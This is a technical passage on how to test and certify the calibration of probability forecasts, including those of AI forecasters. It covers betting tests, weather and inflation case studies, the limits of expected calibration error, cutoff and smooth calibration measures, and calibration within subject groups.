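A gambler who always backs 70% against the forecaster's 80% loses money in the long run whenever the true rate is above 75.2%, even if 80% is also wrong. In that case the gambler has overstated the forecaster's error, and 80% describes the outcomes better than 70% does. Understating the error does less harm. If the true rate is 70% and the gambler backs 75%, reaching 20 times the starting stake takes 138 questions instead of 106.

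Learning roughly doubles the number of questions in the middle rows. Even if all 251 questions in Lightning Rod Labs' Polymarket test had carried a forecast of 80%, the learning gambler would have reached 20 only if about 71% or fewer of the events had happened.

Another way to hedge is to divide the starting money among several rivals. With ten equal shares, the share bet on the correct rival has to grow by a factor of 200 instead of 20. In the 70% case this takes at most about 188 questions.

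Real forecasts are not all 80%, so the gambler also needs a correction that carries over from one forecast to the next. Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, study rules that adjust $\lambda_t$ toward the value that would have earned the most on the record so far. They cap the stake at one half in either direction for forecasts anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the gambler can lose at most half the wealth on any question. The cap does little harm here, since a stake of −0.5 in the 70% example needs 110 questions.

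Durand and Wintenberger also simulate a test of whether one forecaster's Brier score is at least as good as another's. An older version of this test requires the evaluator to guess the true probabilities as a blend of the two sets of forecasts. It rejected fastest when the guess was correct, and it lost all power when the worse forecaster's weight in the blend was one half or more. The rules that learned their stakes did about as well as averaging over all the guesses. They don't require the evaluator to have a prior opinion about the error, which Durand and Wintenberger consider a considerable advantage.

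The gambler still needs some idea of the form of the forecaster's error. Using a single $\lambda$ for every question detects forecasts that are too high overall, but it misses an overconfident forecaster whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low, because the gains on one group cancel the losses on the other. The gambler should instead bet on probabilities closer to 50% than that forecaster's, and learn how much closer they should be.

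### Simulations and German weather

Arnold and colleagues built tests of this kind for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. The tests use the probability that each forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred, which is called the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecasts are right, PIT values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler draws a curve over that range with an area of 1 under it, and the curve's height at the next PIT value multiplies the gambler's wealth. A sloping curve is a bet that the forecasts are too high or too low, while a U-shaped curve is a bet that they are overconfident, because too many outcomes then land in the tails.

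The simulations drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution. The forecasts had a mean wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, a spread parameter wrong by up to 0.5, or both. Each test had up to 360 outcomes and a 5% error rate, and the researchers ran each combination 5,000 times. They compared two betting tests with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check applied once to the whole sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting a wrong mean, and the betting tests were better at detecting a wrong spread.

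In that comparison, the gambler could stop and reject as soon as the wealth reached 20. When only the final wealth counted, the betting tests rejected less often than the standard tests. An evaluator who will look only once, on a date fixed in advance, therefore has little reason to use a betting test.

In the simulations, bets from a two-parameter family of curves generally detected errors more often than bets that could take any smooth shape, though the difference shrank as the sample grew. In a version with 21 possible outcomes, a gambler who learned all 21 frequencies separately had little power to detect errors.

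Arnold and colleagues' case study used forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations, made one, two and three days ahead. The forecasts were the European weather centre's raw output, corrected by a statistical model fitted to data from 2002 to 2008. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, about 1,870 days per station, and the gambler spent the first year learning without betting.

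At Schwerin, the PIT values of the one-day wind forecasts looked almost uniform over the whole period, and the gambler's wealth ended near zero. But at the end of 2011 it was above ten million. The forecasts' bias then reversed, and the gambler kept betting on the old bias. The 2011 rejection of calibration remains valid. These forecasts were one of 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, but dividing ten million by 198 to account for the multiple tests still leaves about 50,000.

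At Helgoland, the gambler gained on the one-day temperature forecasts only in the first half of each year. The forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. The correction model split the year into April to September and October to March, so it could not capture this difference.

### Inflation forecasts

Grob and colleagues applied the same test to monthly forecasts of annual inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Nine models made forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, each fitted only to data up to the month of the forecast. There were 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 175 for the euro area and 305 for Switzerland. They treated a wealth of 100 as a clear rejection and ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full samples for comparison.

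The largest errors were easy to find. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the wealth from betting against the overconfident Bayesian vector autoregressions for the United States reached between $10^{15}$ and $10^{36}$, depending on the model version and the horizon. The standard test did not reject these models at the one-month horizon.

The dynamic factor model summarizes many economic series in a few common trends. Its one-month forecasts for the United States were too cautious in the 1990s, and the gambler's wealth rose to about $10^4$. In the early 2000s the forecasts were too confident, and the wealth fell because the gambler was still betting that they were too cautious. Over the full sample the errors offset each other so well that the standard test gave a p-value of 0.97. For the euro area the wealth stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about $10^7$, while the standard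 test gave a p-value of 0.815.

The betting test did not always find more evidence against the forecasts than the standard test did. One-month euro-area forecasts from a random forest, a machine-learning method, had a p-value of 0.004 in the standard test. The wealth of a gambler betting against them reached 100 early on but was then below 1 for most of the period. Nine models, four horizons and three regions give 108 series, so a single peak of 100 is weak evidence.

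At longer horizons, the standard test also rejected some forecasts against which the gambler gained nothing. Those p-values are hard to trust because the test assumes independent PIT values, and forecasts that overlap in time can have dependent PIT values even when they are calibrated.

### When questions overlap

The same dependence invalidates the simple product of bets. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 50% to each of eight questions that are all open at once, and all eight resolve the same way because they depend on whether the same government falls. A gambler who bets half the current wealth on "yes" each time multiplies it by 1.5 if the answer is yes and by 0.5 if it is no. With probability one half, the gambler ends with $1.5^8\approx 25.6$ times the starting wealth. This exceeds the factor of 20 at which a 5% test rejects, so a test that should wrongly reject a true claim at most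 5% of the time does so half the time.

This happens because each bet is fair given what people knew at the time of the forecast, but not given the outcomes of other questions that were still open then. If outcomes arrive $k$ steps late, the evaluator therefore splits the record into $k$ interleaved parts. One-year forecasts made every month, for example, need twelve. If questions vary in length, the evaluator can assign each new question to any part with no open question. The number of parts needed is then the largest number of questions open at once.

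Within each part, the product of bets is a test martingale, but the same news affects different parts, so the evaluator has to combine them carefully. There are three ways to do this.

By Ville's inequality, one divided by the highest wealth a part has reached is a valid p-value. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that the harmonic mean of $k$ p-values, multiplied by $e\ln k$, is also a valid p-value, however the parts depend on each other. The threshold of $20\,e\ln k$ for the average of the highest wealths follows from this result. It is about 38 for two parts, 135 for twelve, and 338 for a service with 500 questions open at once.

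The evaluator may stop on any day and keep the ordinary threshold of 20 for the average of the current wealths, but must wait for the open questions to resolve and count their results before applying the threshold. The average may fall below 20 during the wait.

To account for open bets, the evaluator discounts the average current wealth by multiplying it by the worst factor that any open bet could still produce. Grob and colleagues warn that this can be very conservative, because a bet on a PIT value can have a worst factor close to zero. The discount affects yes/no questions with moderate stakes much less. If no bet can lose more than half the wealth, it raises the threshold from 20 to at most 40. In the example of 80% against 70%, the worst factor is 0.875, so the threshold rises only to about 23.

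A larger drawback of all three is that each part contains only a fraction of the questions. If all twelve parts in that example grow at the average rate, reaching a threshold of 23 takes about 1,330 questions instead of 106, and reaching 135 takes about 2,090. The average usually gets there sooner because it is dominated by a few parts that grow faster by chance, but splitting still greatly increases the number of questions needed.

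The inflation study shows this effect. A year ahead, the euro-area record leaves at most 15 forecasts in each part. For US forecasts three months ahead, the wealth against the dynamic factor model jumped during the 2008 crisis. For those six months ahead, it rose much less, and strong evidence came only with the inflation of 2021. Very large errors were still detectable at longer horizons, where the wealth against the same model in the euro area reached between $10^{12}$ and $10^{25}$.

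In the German weather data, the wealth from betting against the uncorrected wind forecasts for Helgoland passed $10^8$ in less than a month at one day ahead, after 416 days at two days ahead, and after 1,428 days at three. Part of that difference may reflect better calibration at longer lead times.

### Forecasts revised while a question is open

An evaluator does not always have to wait for outcomes. Many systems update a forecast repeatedly before the question resolves, and the claim that each of these probabilities was right also constrains the updates. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ are successive forecasts of one event, each using at least the information behind the earlier ones, then

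$$E[p_{i+1}\mid p_1,\dots,p_i]=p_i.$$

The forecasts form a martingale, which means that today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. A forecaster who expects to be at 65% tomorrow should therefore forecast 65% today. If today's forecast is 60% and tomorrow's poll will move it to either 70% or 40%, the move to 70% must have a probability of two thirds.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated probability forecast sequences and measure-valued martingales*, prove that a sequence of forecasts for the same outcome is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome itself, form a martingale. To test for calibration, the evaluator checks each forecast except the last against an artificial outcome drawn at random from the next forecast, and checks the last against the real outcome. If the sequence is calibrated, the resulting probability integral transform (PIT) values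 are independent and uniform.

For yes/no questions, a gambler can skip the random draw and bet on the revision, with the factor $1+\lambda(p_{i+1}-p_i)$. The limits on $\lambda$ are the same as before. Because probabilities are bounded, this linear bet, which Durand and Wintenberger analyze, is a statistical test of the martingale property. Wilkinson and Ferro knew of no such test for a plain series of numbers.

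The classic fault this test can find is slow updating, which the economist William Nordhaus discussed in 1987. Wilkinson and Ferro model a forecaster who knows the best estimate but moves only halfway toward it each time. If the best estimate jumps from 40% to 60% and stays there, the forecasts go to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on. A gambler who notices this bets that each rise will be followed by another. With $\lambda=1$, the step from 50% to 55% multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.05, and 62 such wins take it past 20 before any question has resolved.

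Revisions can also avoid the problem of overlap if the service updates all its open forecasts daily. The gambler divides the wealth among the open questions each morning and values the bets at the new forecasts each evening. Every day's bets are then complete before the next day's begin, so the daily factors can be multiplied without splitting the record. The eight questions about one government would count as a single bet. However, this requires a stronger hypothesis, since every daily forecast must now be right given everything known that day, including the news on all the other questions.

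A good result on revisions is only weak evidence that forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance and never revises it passes every check except the last, which compares the forecast with the outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro describe their test as mainly one of internal consistency, and point out that a calibrated sequence would probably still pass if an evaluator scored it against an unrelated event. They also construct a sequence of three forecasts that is miscalibrated even though each neighbouring pair passes. Comparing the first forecast with the third reveals the error.

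### Why low wealth certifies nothing

Some errors are too small for any gambler to find. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 90%, 99%, 99.9%, and so on to a series of events that are all certain to happen. Every forecast is wrong, but a gambler who knows this and stakes everything on "yes" each time multiplies their money by only $1/(0.9\times 0.99\times 0.999\times\cdots)\approx 1.12$, even after an infinite number of questions.

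The errors can also involve uncertain events. If the forecaster always gives 80%, and the true chance is lower by ten percentage points on question 1, five on question 2 and $10/t$ on question $t$, a gambler who knows every true chance has a total expected log growth of only about 0.05 over the whole infinite record. Durand and Wintenberger examine how slowly an average error must shrink for a learning gambler to detect it. Their guarantee covers average errors that shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ questions, when the outcomes stay as uncertain as they are at 80%.

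Other errors are large but follow no pattern that the gambler can see. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who knows the right distribution for tomorrow's value, but mixes it equally with a copy shifted one standard deviation up or down at the toss of a coin. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values are exactly uniform and independent. A gambler who sees only those values can never expect to gain, but one who also sees which way each forecast leans can, because outcomes tend to fall on the opposite side of the forecast's center.

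What an evaluator chooses to look at matters even more when forecasts cover many quantities at once, such as wind speeds across a map of Europe. The evaluator has to reduce each map to one number before testing it. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend using several summaries, for instance the average and the variance across the map, because each is sensitive to different errors.

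A record of yes/no forecasts can hide large errors. Forecaster A gave 50% to events that each had a 90% or a 10% chance, so every forecast was off by 40 points. If the two kinds of event are equally common and come in random order, A's forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution as those of a forecaster whose every 50% was right. A test that uses only this record will therefore certify both forecasters equally often. If it wrongly certifies A at most 5% of the time, it will also certify the perfect forecaster at most 5% of the time, even if it only has to certify an average error below 35 points.

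## "Its calibration error is below 0.05"

Forecaster A is wrong by 40 points every time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because half of its events happen. A bound on the ECE therefore claims much less than conditional calibration does. Write $\eta(v) = P(y=1 \mid p=v)$ for the true frequency of events forecast at $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = E\,|\eta(p)-p|.$$

The ECE is an average over every forecast the process might produce, so an evaluator can only estimate it from a record. Most results about the ECE assume that the questions are drawn independently from a process that does not change.

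A small ECE is useful to someone who must act on the forecasts. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) consider a user such as an airline that cancels a flight whenever the forecast probability of severe weather reaches a cutoff $\tau$. A needless cancellation carries a loss of $\tau$ and a flight into a storm carries a loss of $1-\tau$, so $\tau$ is the right cutoff if the probabilities are correct. They prove that the airline's average loss exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the same forecasts by at most the ECE.

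### What papers report

Most papers use the name ECE for something else, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes in its evaluation of AI forecasters on prediction-market questions. They sort the $n$ forecasts into bins and compute

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts with average $\bar p_b$, and a share $\bar y_b$ of its events happened.

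Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to forecast and tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions. With ten bins of equal size, the estimated ECE was 0.062 for seven runs of the model combined (bootstrap interval 0.041 to 0.082), 0.093 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.043 for the market's own prices. Only the market's estimate was below 0.05, and it does not show that the market's true ECE is below 0.05, because binning distorts the estimate in both directions.

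Noise raises the measured expected calibration error (ECE). Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in each bin differs from the average forecast by chance, and ECE uses absolute differences, so they don't cancel. With ten equally full bins and forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on average over $n$ questions. That is 0.03 for 1,265 questions and 0.08 for the 150 questions on which *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) compared GPT-5 with three other models. For the 251 questions in Lightning Rod Labs' live test it is 0.06, the same as the company's model scored, although the expected score would be lower if the forecasts were close to 0% or 100%. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a small DeepSeek model had an average ECE of 0.263 on random subsets of 50 test items and 0.240 on subsets of 500.

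Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, which lowers the estimate. If events forecast at 71% happen 81% of the time and events forecast at 79% happen 69% of the time, a bin from 70% to 80% can look perfect. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer forecasts, so they add noise. The number of bins can determine whether a system meets a target of 0.05. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 842 questions, a confidence signal read from a model's internal state had an ECE of 0.0500 with 15 bins and 0.0338 with 10.

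An evaluator can correct for the noise by simulation. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes how to do this for a model that gives a confidence with each decision. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences, simulates outcomes as if those confidences were perfectly calibrated, and computes the binned error, repeating this 300 times. The model's real score counts as evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated scores. In the paper's example, two of four groups of decisions did not exceed that threshold. The procedure can refute perfect calibration, but a score below the threshold does not certify any level of calibration.

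Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the upward bias by splitting the data. Let $s(v)$ be a guess at the direction of the error at each forecast level, with $s(v)=1$ if events forecast at $v$ happen too often and $s(v)=-1$ if they happen too rarely. Then

$$E[s(p)(y-p)] = E[s(p)(\eta(p)-p)] \le \mathrm{ECE},$$

with equality if every guess is correct. The evaluator learns $s$ from one part of the record and averages $s(p)(y-p)$ over the other. Bad guesses can only lower the expected result. Berta and colleagues tried many estimators on 176 classifiers with artificial outcomes, for which they knew the true error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while the split versions did so in 13% to 34%. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple case.

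The split estimate is enough to refute a claimed bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its expected value. For 600 held-out questions, the probability that the estimate exceeds the average error of those forecasts by more than 0.05 is at most 5%. A result above 0.10 would therefore refute a claim that this error is below 0.05, whatever the shape of $\eta$. Certifying the claim requires an upper bound on the ECE, which is much harder to get.

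### Errors too fine to see

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to many decimal places, spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and we divide that range into a billion tiny cells. In each cell, events happen either ten percentage points more often than stated or ten points less often, and a coin toss for each cell fixed the direction in advance. The forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.1.

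Suppose the record has 1,000 questions. The chance that any two of the forecasts fall in the same cell is about $1000^2/(2\times 10^9) = 0.0005$. If no two do, each outcome depends on a separate coin toss, and to anyone who does not know the results of the tosses, each event has exactly the stated probability. The record then has the same distribution as a perfectly calibrated forecaster's. A test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time therefore detects this one only about 5% of the time, on average over the coin tosses. For at least one pattern of cells, then, the test fails to detect the miscalibration about 95% of the time. A larger record does not solve the problem, because the same argument applies with smaller cells.

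*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem based on this idea. For any test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a record of any size, there are processes with an ECE of at least 0.1 that the test misses with probability arbitrarily close to $1-\alpha$. This holds even if $\eta$ has no jumps.

The same example shows that an ECE below 0.05 can't be certified, for the reason given for forecaster A. If a test wrongly certifies these zigzag forecasters at most 5% of the time, it will also certify a perfect forecaster at most about 5% of the time.

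Rossellini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a developer could guarantee. They consider procedures that take $n$ questions with their outcomes and return a forecaster whose ECE is almost certainly small, whatever process generates the data. They prove that if outcomes are reasonably uncertain, nearly all of that forecaster's probabilities must fall on at most $n^2$ distinct values. A reliable test for a small ECE would contradict this result, because a developer could train any model on half of the data, test it on the other half, and publish the model if it passed or a constant forecast if it failed. If the model was well calibrated and had a continuous range of outputs, the published forecaster would have a small ECE and far more than $n^2$ values.

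The limit exists because a record without repeated values doesn't show how often events happen at any single value. Suppose the forecasts are all close to 70% and never repeat. Each event might have a 70% chance, or the value might fix the outcome, so that the event always happens at 70% of the values and never happens at the other 30%. The ECE is close to 0 in the first case and $0.7\times 0.3 + 0.3\times 0.7 = 0.42$ in the second, but the two records look the same. Repeats become common in a record of $n$ forecasts only when there are fewer than about $n^2$ possible values.

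### From 0 to 3/8

The ECE can also change enormously when the forecasts hardly change at all. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which 75% of events happen and a forecaster gives 75% every time. The ECE is zero. Now move each forecast by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction, so that events that will happen get $0.75-\varepsilon$ and events that will not happen get $0.75+\varepsilon$. Everything forecast at the lower value happens and nothing forecast at the higher value does, so

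$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.75\,(0.25+\varepsilon) + 0.25\,(0.75+\varepsilon) = \tfrac38 + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the forecasts are 74.9% and 75.1%, and the ECE is 0.376. Here a short record is enough to reveal the error, because only two forecast values occur. But with ten equal-width bins, both values fall in the bin from 70% to 80%, and the binned estimate is near zero. With twenty, a bin boundary at 75% separates them, and the estimate is near 0.376.

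The large ECE correctly indicates a problem for a user whose cutoff is exactly 75%. That user acts on the 75.1% forecasts, none of which come true, and ignores the 74.9% forecasts, all of which do. The average loss is 0.375, twice the loss from the constant forecast. Someone who knew the pattern could reverse the rule and lose nothing. The change makes no difference to a user whose cutoff is 60%, since both values are above it.

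### Forecasts on a grid

If a forecaster uses only a few fixed values, each value recurs often and the impossibility results no longer apply. Many language models come close. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in quiz answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. However, the study measured confidence in quiz answers, not forecasts of events. A system that averages several runs will also use more values, since the average of seven whole percentages can take 701 different values.

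A developer can also create a grid by rounding the published forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding to multiples of 5% worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0002. Any certificate then applies to the rounded forecasts.

For a single value on the grid, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed gap after $n$ questions differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and this probability to 5% gives

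$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2} \approx 738.$$

This covers the worst case. The usual normal approximation gives 384 questions for a forecast of 50% and 138 for one of 10%. To get all ten values right at once, the evaluator allows each an error probability of 0.5%. That requires 1,198 questions per value, or about 12,000 in total if the forecasts are evenly divided among the values, and more if some values are rarely used.

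The ECE is an average over values, so an evaluator who wants only the ECE needs fewer questions. The noise in the estimate is at most the largest of $2^K$ sums, one for each way of giving the $K$ values a plus or a minus sign. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives, with 95% confidence, a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

for the forecasts in the record, however unevenly they fall on the grid. To certify an ECE below 0.05, the estimate and the margin together must be less than 0.05. The last column shows roughly when a perfectly calibrated forecaster reaches that point if it uses all values equally often.

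| Distinct forecast values | Questions for a margin of 0.05 | Questions before a perfect forecaster is certified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 21 (multiples of 5%) | 3,500 | 7,700 |
| 101 (whole percentages) | 14,600 | 34,000 |

A forecaster with a true ECE of 0.03 needs more questions than a perfectly calibrated one because it leaves room for a margin of only 0.02. Reaching that margin takes at least 22,000 questions with 21 forecast values. For the 1,265 questions in Turtel and colleagues' test, the margin with ten bins is 0.063, so the test shows only that the ten-bin error is below 0.125 for their model and below 0.106 for the market. These figures also assume independent outcomes, but several questions about the fate of one government provide little more information than one question.

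### Assuming a smooth curve

An evaluator can assume that a forecaster's miscalibration doesn't zigzag across a billion cells, since that would be a strange way to fail, but no finite record can confirm the assumption.

A common assumption is that the gap $\eta(v)-v$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $v$. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this to turn a bound on the binned error into a bound on the ECE by adding $L$ times the bin width. With $L=1$ and ten bins, this adds 0.1, which is twice the claimed limit. Forty bins add 0.025 and leave 0.025 for noise. Keeping the noise within that margin takes about 25,000 questions, even if the estimated binned error is zero.

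Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, relies on smoothness to detect errors. It computes a squared version of the ECE for several bin widths, subtracts the contribution from noise, and rejects calibration if any result is larger than simulated calibrated forecasters would produce. If the gap is smooth in the sense just described, the smallest error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes almost six times as many questions. Their results also give a reason not to rank systems by binned error. They corrected one image classifier's confidences in several ways and measured each version on 8,000 images. A version with a binned error of 1.84% passed, while another with 1.57% failed a related test for forecasts on a grid.

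In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) provide the upper bounds on calibration error that certification requires. Their weaker assumption limits how much $\eta$ rises and falls in total. If events never become less frequent as the forecast increases, that total is at most 1. They consider this pattern reasonable for a trained classifier, because it is trained to give higher scores to more likely events.

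Their preferred method needs no assumption about $\eta$, because the developer smooths the curve by adding a little random noise to every output. Each noisy forecast then mixes events from neighbouring forecast levels, which averages out rapid swings in the curve. With a noise scale of 1/64, or about 1.6 points, the slope of the new curve is at most 32, whatever the shape of the original. The noise hardly affected how well three classifiers separated positive from negative cases.

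Even so, certifying a bound within about 0.02 of the true error took about ten million samples. For comparison, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew its test questions from a pool of just over 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Ordinary binning often does better than these guarantees suggest. In Ciosek and colleagues' simulations, it was very competitive on three of four artificial curves. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how much data they added. With real data, nobody knows which kind of curve they have.

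### Distance from calibration

Another option is to replace the ECE with the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the 75% example it is at most $\varepsilon$, since moving every forecast back to 75% is enough. This avoids the jump to 3/8, but a user whose cutoff is 75% can't see the problem from such a small value.

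This distance, which Rossellini and colleagues describe as testable, is testable only in a limited sense. Every calibrated forecaster corresponds to a way of sorting the questions into groups and giving each group the true frequency of its events, so the distance is the smallest change to the forecasts that produces such a grouping. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the whole process. Estimating it from data to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $N$ is the number of different questions the process can produce. For forecasts of world events, $N$ has no obvious limit.

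Qiao also finds that with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples, the distance computed from the sample does not exceed the true distance by more than $\varepsilon$. A large computed distance is therefore evidence of a large true distance. But the computed distance may be far below the true one, so a small computed distance is not enough to certify a forecaster.

Qiao's evaluator can see which question each forecast belongs to. An evaluator with only forecasts and outcomes is worse off, because such a record does not show how many kinds of question lie behind each forecast. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, explain that no number of samples then determines the distance. The best substitute is the smooth calibration error,

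$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_{\psi}\; E[\psi(p)(y-p)],$$

where $\psi$ stays between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than its argument does. Allowing every $\psi$ between −1 and 1 would give the ECE. The restriction prevents $\psi$ from switching sign between 74.9% and 75.1%, and it is the reason why about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, up to a constant.

A small smooth error limits the true distance to at most $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$. To certify a distance below 0.05 by this route, an evaluator would have to show that the smooth error is below 0.00008, which would take on the order of a hundred million questions. Certifying that the smooth error itself is below 0.05 is much more realistic. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives a conservative inequality that does not require independent outcomes. It implies that a conditionally calibrated forecaster has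 at most a 5% probability of a smooth error of 0.05 or more on 43,000 questions.

A user with a sharp cutoff can still do very badly even when the smooth error is small. Gopalan and colleagues analyze a remedy in which the user adds random noise to the forecast before deciding. In the 75% example, if the user shifts each forecast by a random amount of up to five points in either direction, they act on about half of the events in each group. Their average loss falls from 0.375 to 0.191, almost as low as with the constant forecast. In general, with a suitable amount of noise, the extra loss compared with any nearby calibrated forecaster is at most a multiple of the square root of the smooth error.

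### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini and colleagues' own proposal is designed for users who act above a cutoff. The Cutoff Calibration Error is

$$\sup_{I}\;\bigl|E[(y-p)\,\mathbf 1\{p\in I\}]\bigr|,$$

where $I$ can be any interval of forecasts. Unlike a binned estimate, it uses no fixed boundaries, so it catches the 75% example with an interval that contains only 74.9%. It ignores zigzags too fine for an interval to isolate. The table compares the measures on the two examples.

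| Measure | Forecasts of 74.9% and 75.1% | Zigzag with a billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.376 | 0.1 |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.188 | almost 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.001 | almost 0 |

A user who acts whenever the forecast reaches the cutoff loses at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error compared with the best monotone rule, one that never stops acting as the forecast rises. A certified bound of 0.05 thus limits this extra loss to 0.10. The ECE's guarantee also covers non-monotone rules, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but Rossellini and colleagues argue that these are an unrealistic standard.

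*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) determines how far such guarantees extend. It considers how much users could reduce their loss by revising the forecasts with the best function from a chosen family before acting. A finite record is enough to determine this for monotone functions and for functions that cross each level only a limited number of times. It is not enough for the family of all functions that change no faster than the forecast, because these can still cross a cutoff any number of times.

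Rossellini and colleagues prove that with 95% confidence the estimate from $n$ independent questions is within $22.4/\sqrt{n}$ of the true Cutoff Calibration Error. A margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 questions, and much of that number comes from loose constants and from covering forecasts not yet made. If the evaluator covers only the $n$ forecasts already in the record, an interval can pick out at most $n(n+1)/2$ different groups of them. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every group gives a margin of 0.05 with about 3,900 questions and 0.025 with about 18,000. This bound holds for forecasts with any number of decimals, so it is the most practical one to certify for an AI forecaster whose forecasts are not restricted to a grid.

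### Checking every day

These sample sizes assume that the evaluator checks the results only once. An evaluator who checks repeatedly and stops at the first good result needs confidence sequences, whose margins are valid at all times simultaneously. With the formula from Howard and colleagues, the margin for a single forecast value shrinks to 0.05 after about 1,720 questions instead of 738. For ten values at once, this takes about 2,200 questions per value instead of 1,198.

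The increase in the number of questions needed is smaller for the ECE of a forecaster with ten values. Applying the formula to all the sign patterns gives a margin of 0.05 after about 3,000 questions instead of 2,000. The evaluator can certify the forecaster on the first evening that the estimate plus the margin is below 0.05. With the extra questions, the evaluator can also drop the assumption of independence, as long as each outcome arrives before the next forecast.

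*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) similarly uses confidence sequences to stop testing as soon as one configuration of a service is clearly the best. In that setting, every observation of a configuration is a fresh draw with the same mean, so a conclusion about past observations also holds for future ones.

If a forecaster changes over time, the margins remain valid, but they apply to the average gap so far. Suppose events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time for 9,000 questions and 65% of the time for the next 1,000. The average gap is 1.5 points and the margin is 2.1 points, so an evaluator will certify that the average gap is below 5 points, although the gap on the latest 1,000 questions is 15 points. If the bias reverses, as it did in the wind forecasts for Schwerin, the average gap can shrink to zero.

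## "It is calibrated on every subject and for rare events"

Errors can cancel between subjects as well as between periods. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 200 questions, half of them about politics and half about the economy:

| Subject | Forecast | Questions | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 70% | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Economy | 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Both | 70% | 200 | 140 | 140 |

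The forecasts were ten points too low on politics and ten points too high on the economy. These errors cancel when an evaluator pools the questions, so the total number of events exactly matches what the forecaster expected. A user who reads only the political forecasts still sees probabilities that are ten points too low.

A forecaster is calibrated within groups if, for every group $g$ and every value $v$ it uses there,

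$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v,\ \text{the question is in } g) = v.$$

The groups may overlap. A question about a Turkish election belongs to the groups for politics, for Turkey, and perhaps for questions that resolve within a month. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the term multicalibration for calibration, up to a small error, on every group in a large collection of such groups.

Testing calibration on more groups also exposes forecasters that are calibrated for trivial reasons. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) describes a hypothetical betting market that gives every team a 50% chance in a sport without draws. The market is perfectly calibrated because each game has one winner and one loser. If home teams win more than half their games, the market fails when an evaluator tests home teams separately.

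### Which groups an evaluator can test

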